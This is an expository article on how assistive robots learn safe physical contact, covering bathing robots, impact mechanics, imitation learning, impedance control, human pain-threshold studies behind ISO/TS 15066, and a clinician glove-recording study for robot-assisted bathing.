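# Learning safe robot touch from human demonstration and contact data

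## What it means for a robot to learn gentle contact

Physically assistive robots help people wash, dress, eat and move when age, illness or injury has made these things hard to do alone. Most are robot arms with a tool at the end, such as a sponge or a fork. Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences, and much of robot safety has meant keeping machines and people apart. An assistive robot has to press on a person's body to do its job, so its safety depends on how it presses. Engineers have long controlled this by limiting force and speed. A newer line of research tries to teach robots gentle contact from recordings of caregivers, forces measured on the skin and the reactions of the person being helped.

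### Washing a forearm

*RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot built at Cornell University that washes, rinses and dries the forearm of a person lying in bed. An overhead camera locates the person's joints, and the robot moves its tool above the forearm. A colour camera and a thermal camera photograph the skin, and a neural network labels each pixel as dry skin, water, soap or background. The thermal image helps because room-temperature water is cooler than skin. Software then plans a path of strokes over the area that needs treatment. To wash, the robot runs a sponge up and down the person's arm at a fixed target force. To dry, it pats the skin, lifting and moving its tool between pats, as care guidelines recommend for people whose skin blisters or tears easily.

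A robot washing a person's arm with a sponge has to keep its contact force, the total push on the body in newtons (N), inside a band. Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram object. Too much force is unsafe, and too little leaves soap on the arm. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) remark in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot could meet the safety standards trivially by staying switched off. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that robots built only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that nobody can work with them.

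In this task, the stroke of the sponge is intended, but the robot's elbow hitting the person's ribs is an accident, and so is a collision when the person's arm jerks up into the tool. In *A survey of Tactile Human–Robot Interactions*, Argall and Billard (2010) similarly distinguished touch that interferes with what the robot is doing, touch that is part of the task or its whole purpose (as in touch therapy), and touch that a person uses to teach the robot. A robot that stopped at every touch would handle many accidents acceptably but couldn't wash anyone, so its controller needs some way to tell these kinds of contact apart. Whether contact is intended doesn't determine whether it does harm, since an intended stroke can bruise and an accidental brush with a padded arm may be harmless.

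### How contact does harm

An impact is a short blow. Zanella and colleagues model it as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the soft tissue. One mass, $m_R$, is the share of the robot's inertia that acts at the point of contact, and the other, $m_H$, is the share of the body that moves with the struck spot. The tissue carries its highest load at the moment of greatest compression, and the energy it has stored by then is

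$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

where $v$ is the speed of approach. Twice the speed means four times the energy and, for a spring, twice the peak force.

A clamped body part can't recoil, so in the model $m_H$ becomes infinite and the fraction equals $m_R$. If the robot's effective mass is 3 kg and the forearm's is 2 kg (the value in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people), the fraction is 1.2 kg for a free forearm and 3 kg for a pinned one. At the same approach speed, the collision with the pinned forearm therefore stores 2.5 times the energy and produces about 1.6 times the peak force. The motors may also keep pushing after the impact, when the tissue can't move away. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), on collisions between robots and human hands, reports that the most severe injuries occur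 in this situation. A factory worker can usually pull back from a bump, but a person with little arm strength lying on a mattress often can't, so the pinned case is probably the better model for bathing.

When pressure is sustained, the area of contact matters as much as the force, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 10 N produces 10 N/cm² through a hard edge of 1 cm², but only 0.5 N/cm² through 20 cm² of sponge. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), a robot wiped people's arms and legs with a large, soft washcloth. The researchers raised their force threshold to 20 N because the cloth spread the load, and the average force stayed below 6 N. Duration also matters, and the limits in ISO/TS 15066, which are based on pain measurements in volunteers, are at least twice as high for contacts under half a second as for longer ones.

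Shear is force along the skin rather than into it, and friction produces some with every wiping stroke. Madan and colleagues limited it partly through hardware, using wire columns inside their sponge holder to restrict how far the lower plate can slide sideways. Recordings often leave shear out. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) had clinicians wear pressure-sensing gloves while bathing volunteers. The gloves do not separate force into the skin from force along it, and the researchers' analysis treats all the measured force as pushing inward.

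Contact that doesn't hurt the skin can still strain a joint. Washing the underside of an arm requires lifting it, and in part of those glove recordings the clinicians raised and lowered the limbs themselves. A sideways push of 20 N at the wrist, 25 cm from the elbow, puts a torque of 5 N·m on the elbow, while the same push right beside the elbow puts almost none on it. A sensor that measures only the size of the push gives the same reading in both cases.

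Sharp tools are even harder to cover with one number, because pain limits for blunt contact do not carry over easily to an edge or a point. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how practitioners read the specification of that name, explains that a sharp edge striking a pinned body part may only graze it at first, but will most likely cut it, and may stab it, if the edge keeps pressing. The cut is less severe if the body part can move away. Researchers cannot ethically run such tests on volunteers, so *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) used pig dew claws in 351 tests and chicken drumsticks in 117 as stand-ins for the human hand.

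Most learning research uses a force limit, chosen by people, above which contact counts as unsafe. Pagliarani and colleagues turn this limit into a margin, $1 - F/F_{\max}$, which is positive while the contact force $F$ stays below the limit $F_{\max}$. They apply this kind of margin to blunt impact and sustained contact, and say that clamping and sharp tools require additional criteria.

### Copying a caregiver

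Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. The person may work by hand, in front of cameras or in sensing gloves, may guide the robot's arm directly, or may steer it remotely. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) explains that each method has drawbacks. When a person demonstrates through the robot, its dynamics can interfere with skilled movement. A person working by hand moves naturally, but the human body behaves differently from the robot that has to copy it.

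The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It begins with pairs. At each instant $t$ the researchers record an observation $o_t$ (say, a camera image, the position of the sponge and a force reading) and the action $a_t$ that the person took, such as the next small movement of the sponge. Ten minutes of washing at ten readings a second yields 6,000 pairs. The researchers then choose a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule that turns an observation into an action; usually it is a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the predicted actions lie as close as possible to the recorded ones:

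$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

If the clinician moved the sponge 10 mm and the policy predicts 8 mm, the squared error for that pair is 4 mm². When a policy outputs probabilities for a range of possible actions, training instead makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

This formula has no term for harm. It penalizes a prediction 2 mm too deep exactly as much as one 2 mm too shallow, though only the deep one presses harder on the skin. Gentleness has to come from the data, because the clinicians were gentle and a good copy of them should be gentle too. This approach is attractive because nobody has to define gentleness in advance, and Tsuji and colleagues include subtle adjustments of force among the skills that imitation can learn efficiently. But it depends on the observations containing whatever the clinician was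 reacting to. Cameras do not measure force, and the hand often hides the skin it is touching.

Learned gentle contact also depends on the robot staying close to recorded situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot as a loop in which each action shapes the next observation. Small errors can therefore carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covers. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a low prediction error does not guarantee success once the policy controls the robot.

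In reinforcement learning, the robot has no person to copy. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its policy to collect more reward. A designer can penalize harm directly, for instance by subtracting points for force above a limit, and the robot may find movements that no demonstrator showed it. But Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that exploration during training can damage the robot or injure people nearby, and a robot must not learn what force is excessive by applying it to a patient. Researchers often train in simulation instead, although contact is what simulators model least reliably, or use "offline" reinforcement learning, which draws only on recorded trials and so has the same gaps as those recordings.

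### What researchers record during contact

Gloves worn by caregivers record skilled touch on a real body. Lakshmipathy and colleagues used gloves with 65 pressure pads each, which measure both where and how hard the hand presses. The gloves perform worst on the gentlest strokes, some of which fell below the sensors' minimum of 0.04 N and could not be distinguished from noise.

A force sensor at the robot's wrist measures the total force and torque on the tool, but not how the load spreads over the skin. Madan and colleagues instead measure force with touch sensors in the gripper's fingers, which they calibrated against a conventional force sensor. They say readings from such low-cost sensors are sometimes noisy and inaccurate, which is one reason they mounted the sponge on springs.

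Artificial skin extends sensing over the robot's body. It can detect the robot's elbow touching someone's ribs, which a wrist sensor misses. Argall and Billard surveyed skins ranging from hard shells, which are rugged but coarse, to soft layers of foam or rubber with sensors inside. RI-MAN's designers based the humanoid's skin pressure range on what a human arm registers while holding a 60 kg person.

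People also supply data by reacting. The direction and size of a push against the robot's arm are both evidence of what the person would prefer. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using such interventions to estimate which robot motions people expect, treating an interrupted motion as evidence against similar motions and a corrected one as evidence in favour. Ratings are cruder, because a single score at the end of a trial cannot show which stroke, if any, was unpleasant. In the Cornell study, participants scored comfort from 1 to 5 after each trial, and the full sequence of washing, rinsing and drying averaged 4.83, though eleven of the twelve participants had no mobility limitations.

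### The spring between the policy and the skin

Learned policies for contact tasks rarely drive the motors directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, they mostly output a target position, a target force or a stiffness setting, and a lower-level controller does the rest. The usual choice is impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper, so that it yields when it meets resistance:

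$$F = K\,(x_{\text{desired}} - x) + D\,(\dot{x}_{\text{desired}} - \dot{x})$$

Here $x_{\text{desired}}$ is the tool's commanded position, $x$ is its actual position, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding speeds. The stiffness $K$ is the force in newtons that the arm applies per metre of position error. The damping $D$ resists differences between the two speeds and keeps the arm from bouncing. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) uses a version with an added inertia term for a robot that hands objects to people.

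Suppose the person raises their forearm by 5 cm and the robot's target stays where it was. The sponge now rests on the skin, 5 cm above its commanded position. Nothing is moving, so the damping term is zero. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, the robot pushes with 200 × 0.05 = 10 N. With 2,000 N/m, the same error produces 100 N, about the weight of a ten-kilogram object. The 2 mm prediction error from earlier adds 0.4 N in the soft setting and 4 N in the stiff one. The harm caused by a learned policy's errors therefore depends heavily on the stiffness, which may be set outside the policy.

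Spring force is stiffness times position error, so *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) limits both. With a stiffness of 200 N/m and a position error capped at 3 cm, the spring force cannot exceed 6 N. The arm therefore cannot overcome resistance above 6 N, even when washing requires it. According to the same paper, without force feedback the stiffness at the tool changes with the arm's posture, so the person may feel a somewhat different stiffness from the one that was set. Impacts also remain possible with a soft spring, and Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot that looks compliant can still do harm through its speed and inertia.

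### Learned, or set by people

The Cornell robot learned to see by training a network on more than a thousand pairs of colour and thermal images, some of human arms and some of a painted, heated manikin (a model body). People decided nearly everything about how it touches. The researchers based the strokes on caregiving guidelines and had occupational therapists validate them. They also tuned the target forces and set the stiffness higher for washing than for patting dry. Before the trials, they adjusted the force for any participant who found it uncomfortable. The comfort score of 4.83 is therefore mainly evidence for those choices and for a well-made sponge holder, and only weak evidence about whether a robot can learn gentle contact.

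Other designs differ in which quantities the robot learns and which people set. A policy can learn the path of the hand from clinicians while an engineer fixes the stiffness. It can also learn the stiffness, the target force, or when to stop, while a person sets only the upper limits. To evaluate a claim that a robot has learned to touch people safely, readers need to know which of these quantities it learned from data and which a person set.

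## Pain and injury experiments that set the limits of contact

Force limits for assistive robots usually come from pain research, in which researchers press on or strike volunteers until it hurts slightly and record the load. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain the reason for using pain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. Nobody has accurate data on the loads at which mild injury begins, partly because collecting them would be unethical, but pain normally begins at a lower load than injury. A robot that stays below the pain threshold should therefore cause no injury.

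This argument assumes that the tissue is healthy, that the person can feel pain, and that "slight pain" means much the same thing across laboratories.

### Pressing and striking 112 people

The broadest of these experiments comes from the Fraunhofer institute and the university in Magdeburg, Germany. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested 44 women and 68 men at 28 places on the body for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). They wanted limits for collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories with no fence between them.

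To imitate pinching, an operator turned a hand crank that pushed a probe into the body at 1 mm per second. The volunteer held a switch and pressed it all the way down at the first slight pain, which made the probe spring back. To imitate a collision, the operator let a pendulum swing into the body. The pendulum weighed 16.5 kg in one series and 6.5 kg in another, roughly the range of mass such a robot brings to an impact. Each blow was 0.05 m/s faster than the last (0.01 m/s on the head), until the volunteer said "stop" or the pendulum reached its top speed of about 1.25 m/s. The pain threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers used the midpoint as their estimate.

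The researchers used two contact surfaces. An aluminium block with rounded edges and a face 14 mm square represented "semi-sharp" parts of a robot, and a film on its face recorded pressure. A soft foam disc 30 mm across represented blunt parts, and with it they recorded only force. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part still. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

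With the blunt disc, average pain onset under pinching ranged from 32 N at the chewing muscle of the jaw to 129 N at the kneecap. Under impact, it ranged from 56 N at the jaw to 310 N at the end joint of the forefinger. For blunt contact, the impact limits were on average 1.8 times as high as the pinching limits, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 times across the body. None of the tests caused even a slight injury. Behrens and colleagues estimate from other human studies that bruising and swelling start at about three times the load at which pain starts.

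The researchers split the 112 volunteers into groups, so the samples for individual tests were smaller. Most blunt tests below the neck had about 40 people, and blunt tests on the head had about 20. The semi-sharp pinching limits come from a control group of eleven.

The experiment also has gaps that matter for care robots. A robot that washes people has to reach the neck, but the study's physicians ruled out testing the muscle at the side of the neck because it lies close to nerves that control essential functions and a blow there could have unpredictable consequences. The researchers estimated the muscle's limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2, a ratio they took from an older study. They also left out sharp shapes because the industrial rules forbid them on the surface of a collaborative robot, but a robot that feeds people may hold a fork.

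### Three people in four

Behrens and colleagues set each proposed limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, following the convention behind the industrial pressure limits. Because 75% of the thresholds lie below the limit, three in four people already feel slight pain when a robot presses exactly that hard. That may be acceptable for a rare accident in a factory, but it is hard to defend for a washing stroke that a robot repeats dozens of times every morning.

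The researchers fitted a curve to the thresholds at each site. It gives the share of people who feel pain at force $F$:

$$P(F)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\ln F-\beta_0-\beta_1 x}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the proportion of men in the group, $\beta_0$ sets the general level of the thresholds, $\beta_1$ is the difference between men and women, and $\alpha$ describes how widely people vary. For blunt pinching of the forearm muscle, the fitted values are $\beta_0=4.14$, $\beta_1=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.26$. The researchers assumed a workforce that is 70% male. With $x=0.7$, a force of 100 N would hurt 75% of people, which is their proposed limit. The same force would hurt 86% of a group of women and 70% of a group of men.

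The difference is larger on the trunk. At the breastbone, the fitted median threshold under blunt pinching is 37 N for women and 70 N for men. The researchers found no consistent difference on the head or at most of the hand sites, but their groups were too small to rule one out. They cite a rule that a test needs at least 41 men and 41 women for a 70% chance of detecting a difference.

The same curve predicts that nine in ten women would feel no pain from a force of about 35 N on the forearm, roughly a third of the proposed limit. A robot that washes older people, most of whom are women, should probably start nearer that figure. Washing needs far less force anyway, as the washcloth robot described earlier showed.

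### From the first pain to the worst bearable pain

In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29 in South Korea past the onset of pain. An operator turned a hand wheel that pressed a probe into 29 sites, one after another. The participant signalled when pressure turned into pain, and the operator kept going until the participant could not bear any more or felt that continuing might injure him.

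Average pain onset ranged from 23.7 N at the most sensitive site to 106.9 N at the least sensitive. Maximum bearable pain ranged from 90.4 N to 429.7 N. The standard deviation of pain onset was more than half the average at both sites, at 16.7 N for the most sensitive and 66.4 N for the least. At the most sensitive site, a participant one standard deviation below the average would feel pain at 7 N. A single limit per body part therefore covers people whose pain thresholds differ several-fold.

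Some of the variation comes from the instructions given to participants. Han and colleagues (2022) placed pain onset at the mild end of a standard pain scale. Park and colleagues (2019), at the same university, placed it at 4 to 5 out of 10 and told their 90 male participants that this was half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. With probes of similar design, a quarter of participants in the 2019 study had thresholds above 91 N/cm² at the abdominal muscle, compared with 39 N/cm² in the 2022 study. Age may explain part of the gap, since everyone in the 2022 study was under 30, and Park and colleagues found thresholds 3 to 33% lower in men under 30 than in older men. But age alone can't explain a more than twofold difference.

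Han and colleagues photographed the skin at least a day after pressing it until participants could bear no more pain. Only a few participants had redness or minor bruising, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. The paper's text reports no skin or blood-vessel reaction of grade 3 or higher, but the caption to its photographs assigns grade 3 to two of them, including purpura (bleeding under the skin).

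From these results they argue that robots could safely use maximum bearable pain as their limit, which would let them work faster, in factories and elsewhere. The experiment is useful evidence about when healthy young skin bruises, but it is a poor basis for care because the participants were fit and rested, and could stop the test at any moment. A bathing robot also fails at its job if it takes a patient to the edge of bearable pain, even if it leaves no bruise.

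### The tables of ISO/TS 15066

ISO/TS 15066 gives a force limit and a pressure limit for sustained contact at 29 places on the body, and a designer has to check both. The limits are 160 N and 180 N/cm² on the forearm muscle, and 65 N and 110 N/cm² on the jaw muscle. For brief contacts the limits double, except on the skull, forehead and face.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe into 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. The force limits for blunt contact are older estimates from the literature, which Behrens and colleagues describe as preliminary. The table below compares some of those force limits with newer measurements for sustained, blunt contact. The Korean columns give the value that a quarter of the participants exceeded, so they can be compared with the 75th-percentile limits from Magdeburg.

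| Site | ISO/TS 15066 limit (N) | Limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues (N) | Pain onset, Han and colleagues (N) | Maximum bearable pain, Han and colleagues (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 111 | 413 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 45 | 236 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 87 | 261 |
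| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 384 |

At most of these sites, the specification's force limit is above the pain threshold found in the newer experiments. In the Korean data, pain began below the official limit at 28 of the 29 sites. According to the Magdeburg curve, about 95% of people would feel pain at 160 N on the forearm muscle. The two newer studies' results for the forearm also differ by more than a factor of two, so neither establishes the right value.

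The pressure column is also questionable. Behrens and colleagues in Magdeburg tested a control group with a probe identical to the one used in Mainz, and the Mainz values were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdominal muscle, the Mainz researchers reported 335 N/cm², against 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg, but they also reported a pain threshold of only 36 N of total force there. Behrens and colleagues point out that the two Mainz figures are inconsistent, because a soft belly spreads the load over at least 1 cm² of the probe, and 335 N/cm² over that area would take about 335 N. The control group of eleven people is weak evidence, but the pressures that Park and colleagues measured were also much closer to the Magdeburg values than to those from Mainz.

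Zanella and colleagues, in their critical review of January 2026, add that the underlying experiments covered only slow, sustained pressing. The specification's drafters took the doubling of the limits for brief contact from other research. The review also finds that current standards include little on prolonged contact, where repeated loading can strain tissue, joints and muscles even if no single push exceeds a limit. Most of the contact in washing and dressing is of this kind.

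### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't measure the force of a collision in advance, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. The conversion uses the two-mass model from the previous section. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ has stored the energy $F^2/2k$. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

$$\frac{F^2}{2k}=\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F=v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

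where $\mu$ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

The forearm's effective mass of 2 kg is more than its anatomical 1.4 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. Zanella and colleagues use a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, whose effective mass by the specification's rule is 5.545 kg. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 1.47 kg. Their speed limits for the forearm imply a tissue stiffness of about 40 N per millimetre, or 40,000 N/m. The square root of 1.47 × 40,000 is about 242, so each metre per second of speed adds about 242 N of peak force.

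At 0.5 m/s, the robot strikes the forearm with 121 N. The specification allows 320 N for a brief contact, so the robot could move at up to 1.32 m/s. Behrens and colleagues in Magdeburg propose lower limits for blunt impact on the lower arm, with 180 N over the bone, 170 N over the muscle and 140 N over the nerve. The lowest of these allows only 0.58 m/s, less than half the speed the specification allows.

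If the forearm is pinned, $\mu$ rises to the robot's full 5.545 kg. Contact at the same 0.5 m/s then produces 235 N, well above the 160 N limit for sustained contact, and the permitted speed drops to 0.34 m/s. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force limit for a trapped limb but still using the mass of a free one. This gives a permitted speed of 0.66 m/s, nearly twice the 0.34 m/s obtained with the correct mass.

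The model is rough because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and also absorbs energy, as Behrens and colleagues note, although other researchers have found its estimate of peak force good enough. How to account for contact area is less settled. Zanella and colleagues write that the official force limits assume a contact of at most 1 cm², so a designer who knows that the real area is larger may raise the limit in proportion. That seems reasonable for small changes in area, but for a 20 cm² sponge it would permit 3,600 N on the forearm muscle, enough to break bones. Spreading the force over a larger area protects the skin, but the joint underneath still takes all of it.

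All these speeds also assume that the robot can identify which body part it might hit. If it can't, it has to treat every possible contact as contact with the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limits the robot to 0.15 m/s for a free collision and 0.10 m/s if the head could be trapped.

### Crash tests with robots

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger of the German Aerospace Center studied injury in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by driving robots into a crash-test dummy's head and a simplified copy of that head. The robots ranged from a 14 kg research arm to a 2,350 kg industrial robot. They rated the impacts with the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car testing that depends on how sharply the head accelerates.

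At speeds up to 2 m/s, impacts from every robot, including the largest, fell in the lowest injury class. Speed mattered far more than the robot's mass because, in the formula above, $\mu$ levels off at the mass of the body part as $m_R$ grows, since a free head or arm is knocked away. In the forearm example, replacing the 5.545 kg robot with one of 1,870 kg, the effective mass of the largest robot tested, raises the force by only 17%.

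This protection disappears when the body part is pinned. In the researchers' simulations of a clamped chest at 2 m/s, the light arm produced about 740 N and the largest robot about 14,300 N.

The reassuring scores for the head also did not rule out broken bones, because the Head Injury Criterion is a poor measure of fracture risk. Haddadin and colleagues measured contact forces in the range that fractures the face, and calculated that a sufficiently heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s. They put the fracture force for the upper jaw at 660 N, about ten times the 65 N limit for the face in ISO/TS 15066. This gives an idea of how far pain limits are below the forces that cause serious injury in healthy adults.

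A robot can reach 660 N even when moving slowly. When its arm is nearly straight, small torques at the joints can produce a very large force along the arm, much as a person can push hard by straightening a bent elbow. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that their light arm, moving slowly, could break the upper jaw of a person whose head was trapped once the arm was within 27 cm of full stretch. Software that detected unexpected torque and stopped the robot reduced this dangerous region to about 2 cm. The simplest remedy is to prevent the arm from getting that straight near a person.

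Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, tested collision-detection software on a person who stood relaxed and could not see the robot coming. When the robot arm hit the person's chest at 0.7 m/s, the software detected the contact within about 14 milliseconds, kept the force below about 75 N and brought it to zero within a tenth of a second. When the robot hit the person's outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s, the first peak of force was over before the software could reduce it. A speed limit is therefore still necessary, because the software limits the push that follows an impact but often cannot reduce the impact itself.

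The same researchers considered an industrial limit of that time, 150 N, too conservative for blunt impacts, because the risk of an elbow fracture reaches 50% only at 1,780 N, more than ten times that force. But 150 N is less cautious as a limit for pain, since it exceeds the impact limit for pain that Behrens and colleagues propose over the nerve of the arm.

A robot holding a blade could stab someone while staying within the 160 N limit for the forearm. Haddadin and colleagues cite forensic experiments in which a knife went through bare skin at an average of 76.5 N, and through three layers of clothing at 173.2 N.

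### Drop tests on pig tissue

The shape of blunter objects also affects how much force causes pain. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a metal wedge (edge radius 5 mm) and a metal cylinder (radius 40 mm) at the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men. The wedge typically caused pain at a lower force. They concluded that one force limit per body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes.

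Haddadin's group had by then built a method around this idea. They dropped weights of different mass and shape onto pig tissue at different speeds, and clinical analysis of the damage showed which combinations caused injury. For each shape, the results map the robot's effective mass and speed to the resulting injury. A designer chooses the worst acceptable injury and reads off the highest permitted speed for each mass. As the robot moves, its controller calculates the effective mass in the direction of travel, looks up the permitted speed for the part that would strike first, and slows the robot if necessary.

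The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, so it has to be recalculated constantly. ISO/TS 15066 instead uses a single value, the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. Zanella and colleagues warn that this value is too high in some postures, which only makes the robot slower than necessary, but too low in others, which makes the resulting speed limit unsafe.

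For care robots, the map has advantages over a table of pain thresholds because it accounts for the tool and doesn't depend on anyone reporting pain. However, it relies on dead pig skin, which resembles human skin mechanically but can't bruise and heal as living tissue does. The map also doesn't measure distress, and a collision well below the injury threshold may still frighten someone out of ever using the robot again. Such tests don't cover the slow pressing and rubbing that make up most of a bath.

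### Who was not in the experiments

All of these volunteers were healthy, and most were young or middle-aged. Behrens and colleagues accepted people of working age, which in Germany they took as 16 to 67, and excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or bias the results. Park and colleagues tested men between 20 and 50. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, stroke, abnormal sensation, or diseases of the nerves, muscles or joints. These rules were sensible for experiments that deliberately hurt people, but they also exclude a large share of those who need help with washing and dressing.

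None of the studies tested children under 16, so they did not measure the load at which a child feels pain. According to the formula, the peak force of a free collision is lower for a child because a child's limb is lighter than an adult's, but the lower weight does not protect a limb that is trapped.

Frail skin is a harder problem, because it may be injured before the person feels pain. The factor of three between pain and bruising comes from healthy volunteers. Park and colleagues found that older men felt pain at higher pressures than younger ones. If that trend continued into old age while the skin became easier to tear, the margin between pain and injury would shrink. This is conjecture, since the older men were on average only 38. But no experiment described here rules it out, and none measured the sideways rubbing that might tear such skin. The Magdeburg pinching device couldn't record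 rubbing because its sensor measured force in only one direction.

This method cannot measure a pain limit for people who feel no pain in the part of the body being tested, as can happen with diabetes or after a spinal injury. The experiment ends when the volunteer presses a switch, and someone with a numb leg would never press it. Limits from other people's pain may still protect that leg if its tissue is sound. If it isn't, the designer needs to know the load at which injury starts, and researchers don't have that figure. Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had looked for the onset of injury in several living people. According to Zanella and colleagues, existing injury estimates come mainly from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor guides to mild damage.

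Some designers of care robots use only a fraction of the industrial limit. This is prudent, but they have to choose the fraction by judgement because nobody has measured what frail or numb skin can safely bear from a robot.

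## Bathing people from recordings of clinicians' hands

Pain experiments give a rough upper limit on contact force for healthy adults, but a good wash uses far less. Lakshmipathy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh recorded clinicians bathing volunteers to find out how caregivers press, then had a robot repeat the back-washing strokes on a manikin.

### Thirty-six minutes of bathing

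Three clinicians with experience of assisted bathing, all women aged 30 to 32, each washed two able-bodied volunteers. The volunteers were three men and three women aged 22 to 31. Each volunteer sat upright on a stool, wearing 52 reflective markers, while the clinician used a wet wipe on their skin or the clothing covering it. The researchers asked the clinicians to bathe the volunteers as they would a patient.

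Besides the 65 pressure pads described earlier, each of the clinicians' gloves had 23 markers on the back. Twenty cameras tracked the markers 120 times a second, and the gloves measured pressure 10 times a second. The team made 128 short recordings, each of one body part, with about 257,000 frames in total. At 120 frames a second, that is about 36 minutes of bathing, or about 17 seconds per recording. This is very little data for robot learning. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites RT-1, a general-purpose robot model that needed about 130,000 demonstrations collected over 17 months.

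The researchers sorted the captures by how much the volunteer helped. The volunteer held up their own limb in "limited" assistance, and the clinician raised and lowered it in "full" assistance. The researchers also sorted the captures by pressure, "mild" or "strong", but didn't define either word for the clinicians, who may have interpreted them differently. The paper's breakdown by body part includes 60 captures of arms, 12 of the back, 8 of the neck and one of the face. These counts are approximate, because the full breakdown adds up to 138 captures instead of 128.

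### Finding where the hand touched

Cameras can track markers, but the hand hides the contact from them. The researchers therefore fitted standard digital models of a body and a hand to the markers, with each model's surface made of small triangles. In the first fit, fingers bent in impossible ways and the hands hovered a median of 1.7 cm above the skin, largely because the software modelled a bare hand and the clinicians wore gloves.

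The researchers corrected the hand in two passes. The first replaced it with a model whose joints cannot bend past their anatomical limits. The second pass used the pressure pads. If a pad registers pressure, it is probably touching the body, so the software finds the nearest point on the skin and pulls the two together. In the second pass the software minimizes

$$\lambda_s\sum_i \lVert v_i-\hat v_i(\theta)\rVert^2+\lambda_j\lVert\theta-\theta_p\rVert^2+\lambda_c\sum_k\lVert h_k(\theta)-b_k\rVert^2$$

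where $\theta$ is the list of joint angles. The first term keeps the surface of the corrected hand, $\hat v_i$, near the original fit, $v_i$. The second discourages large changes from the existing joint angles, $\theta_p$. The third shrinks the distance between each active pad, $h_k$, and its point on the skin, $b_k$. The weights $\lambda_s$, $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda_c$ were 1, 50 and 40.

In ten sample recordings, the median gap fell from 1.7 cm to 0.5 cm. The third term minimizes this distance, so the improvement mainly confirms that the fitting procedure works and is weaker evidence of where the hand really was. An error of half a centimetre matters little on the back but a lot beside an eye.

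Some pads also registered pressure when the clinician was only gripping the wipe between thumb and palm. A drop in pressure was also ambiguous, because the hand might have left the skin or just pressed more lightly. The researchers needed the hand's motion and shape to interpret the pressure, and some cases were still unclear.

### Moving a stroke to another body

The researchers stored each contact as a place on the body, so that they could transfer it to a body of another size. Every body they fit with the model has the same triangles in the same anatomical places, only stretched or shrunk. A point $p$ inside a triangle with corners $A$, $B$ and $C$ is a weighted average of the corners:

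$$p=w_A A+w_B B+w_C C,\qquad w_A+w_B+w_C=1$$

Suppose the clinician's fingertip touches a triangle between the shoulder blades at weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same triangle and weights give the corresponding spot on a much larger manikin. A washing stroke is then a patch of these points moving across the body.

The team first tried the usual method of moving the robot's wrist along the path of the clinician's wrist. This worked badly because the robot arm had limited reach and the clinician's path depended on one volunteer's shape and movements. Instead, they had software search for arm positions that would bring the contact regions of the hand onto the moving patch.

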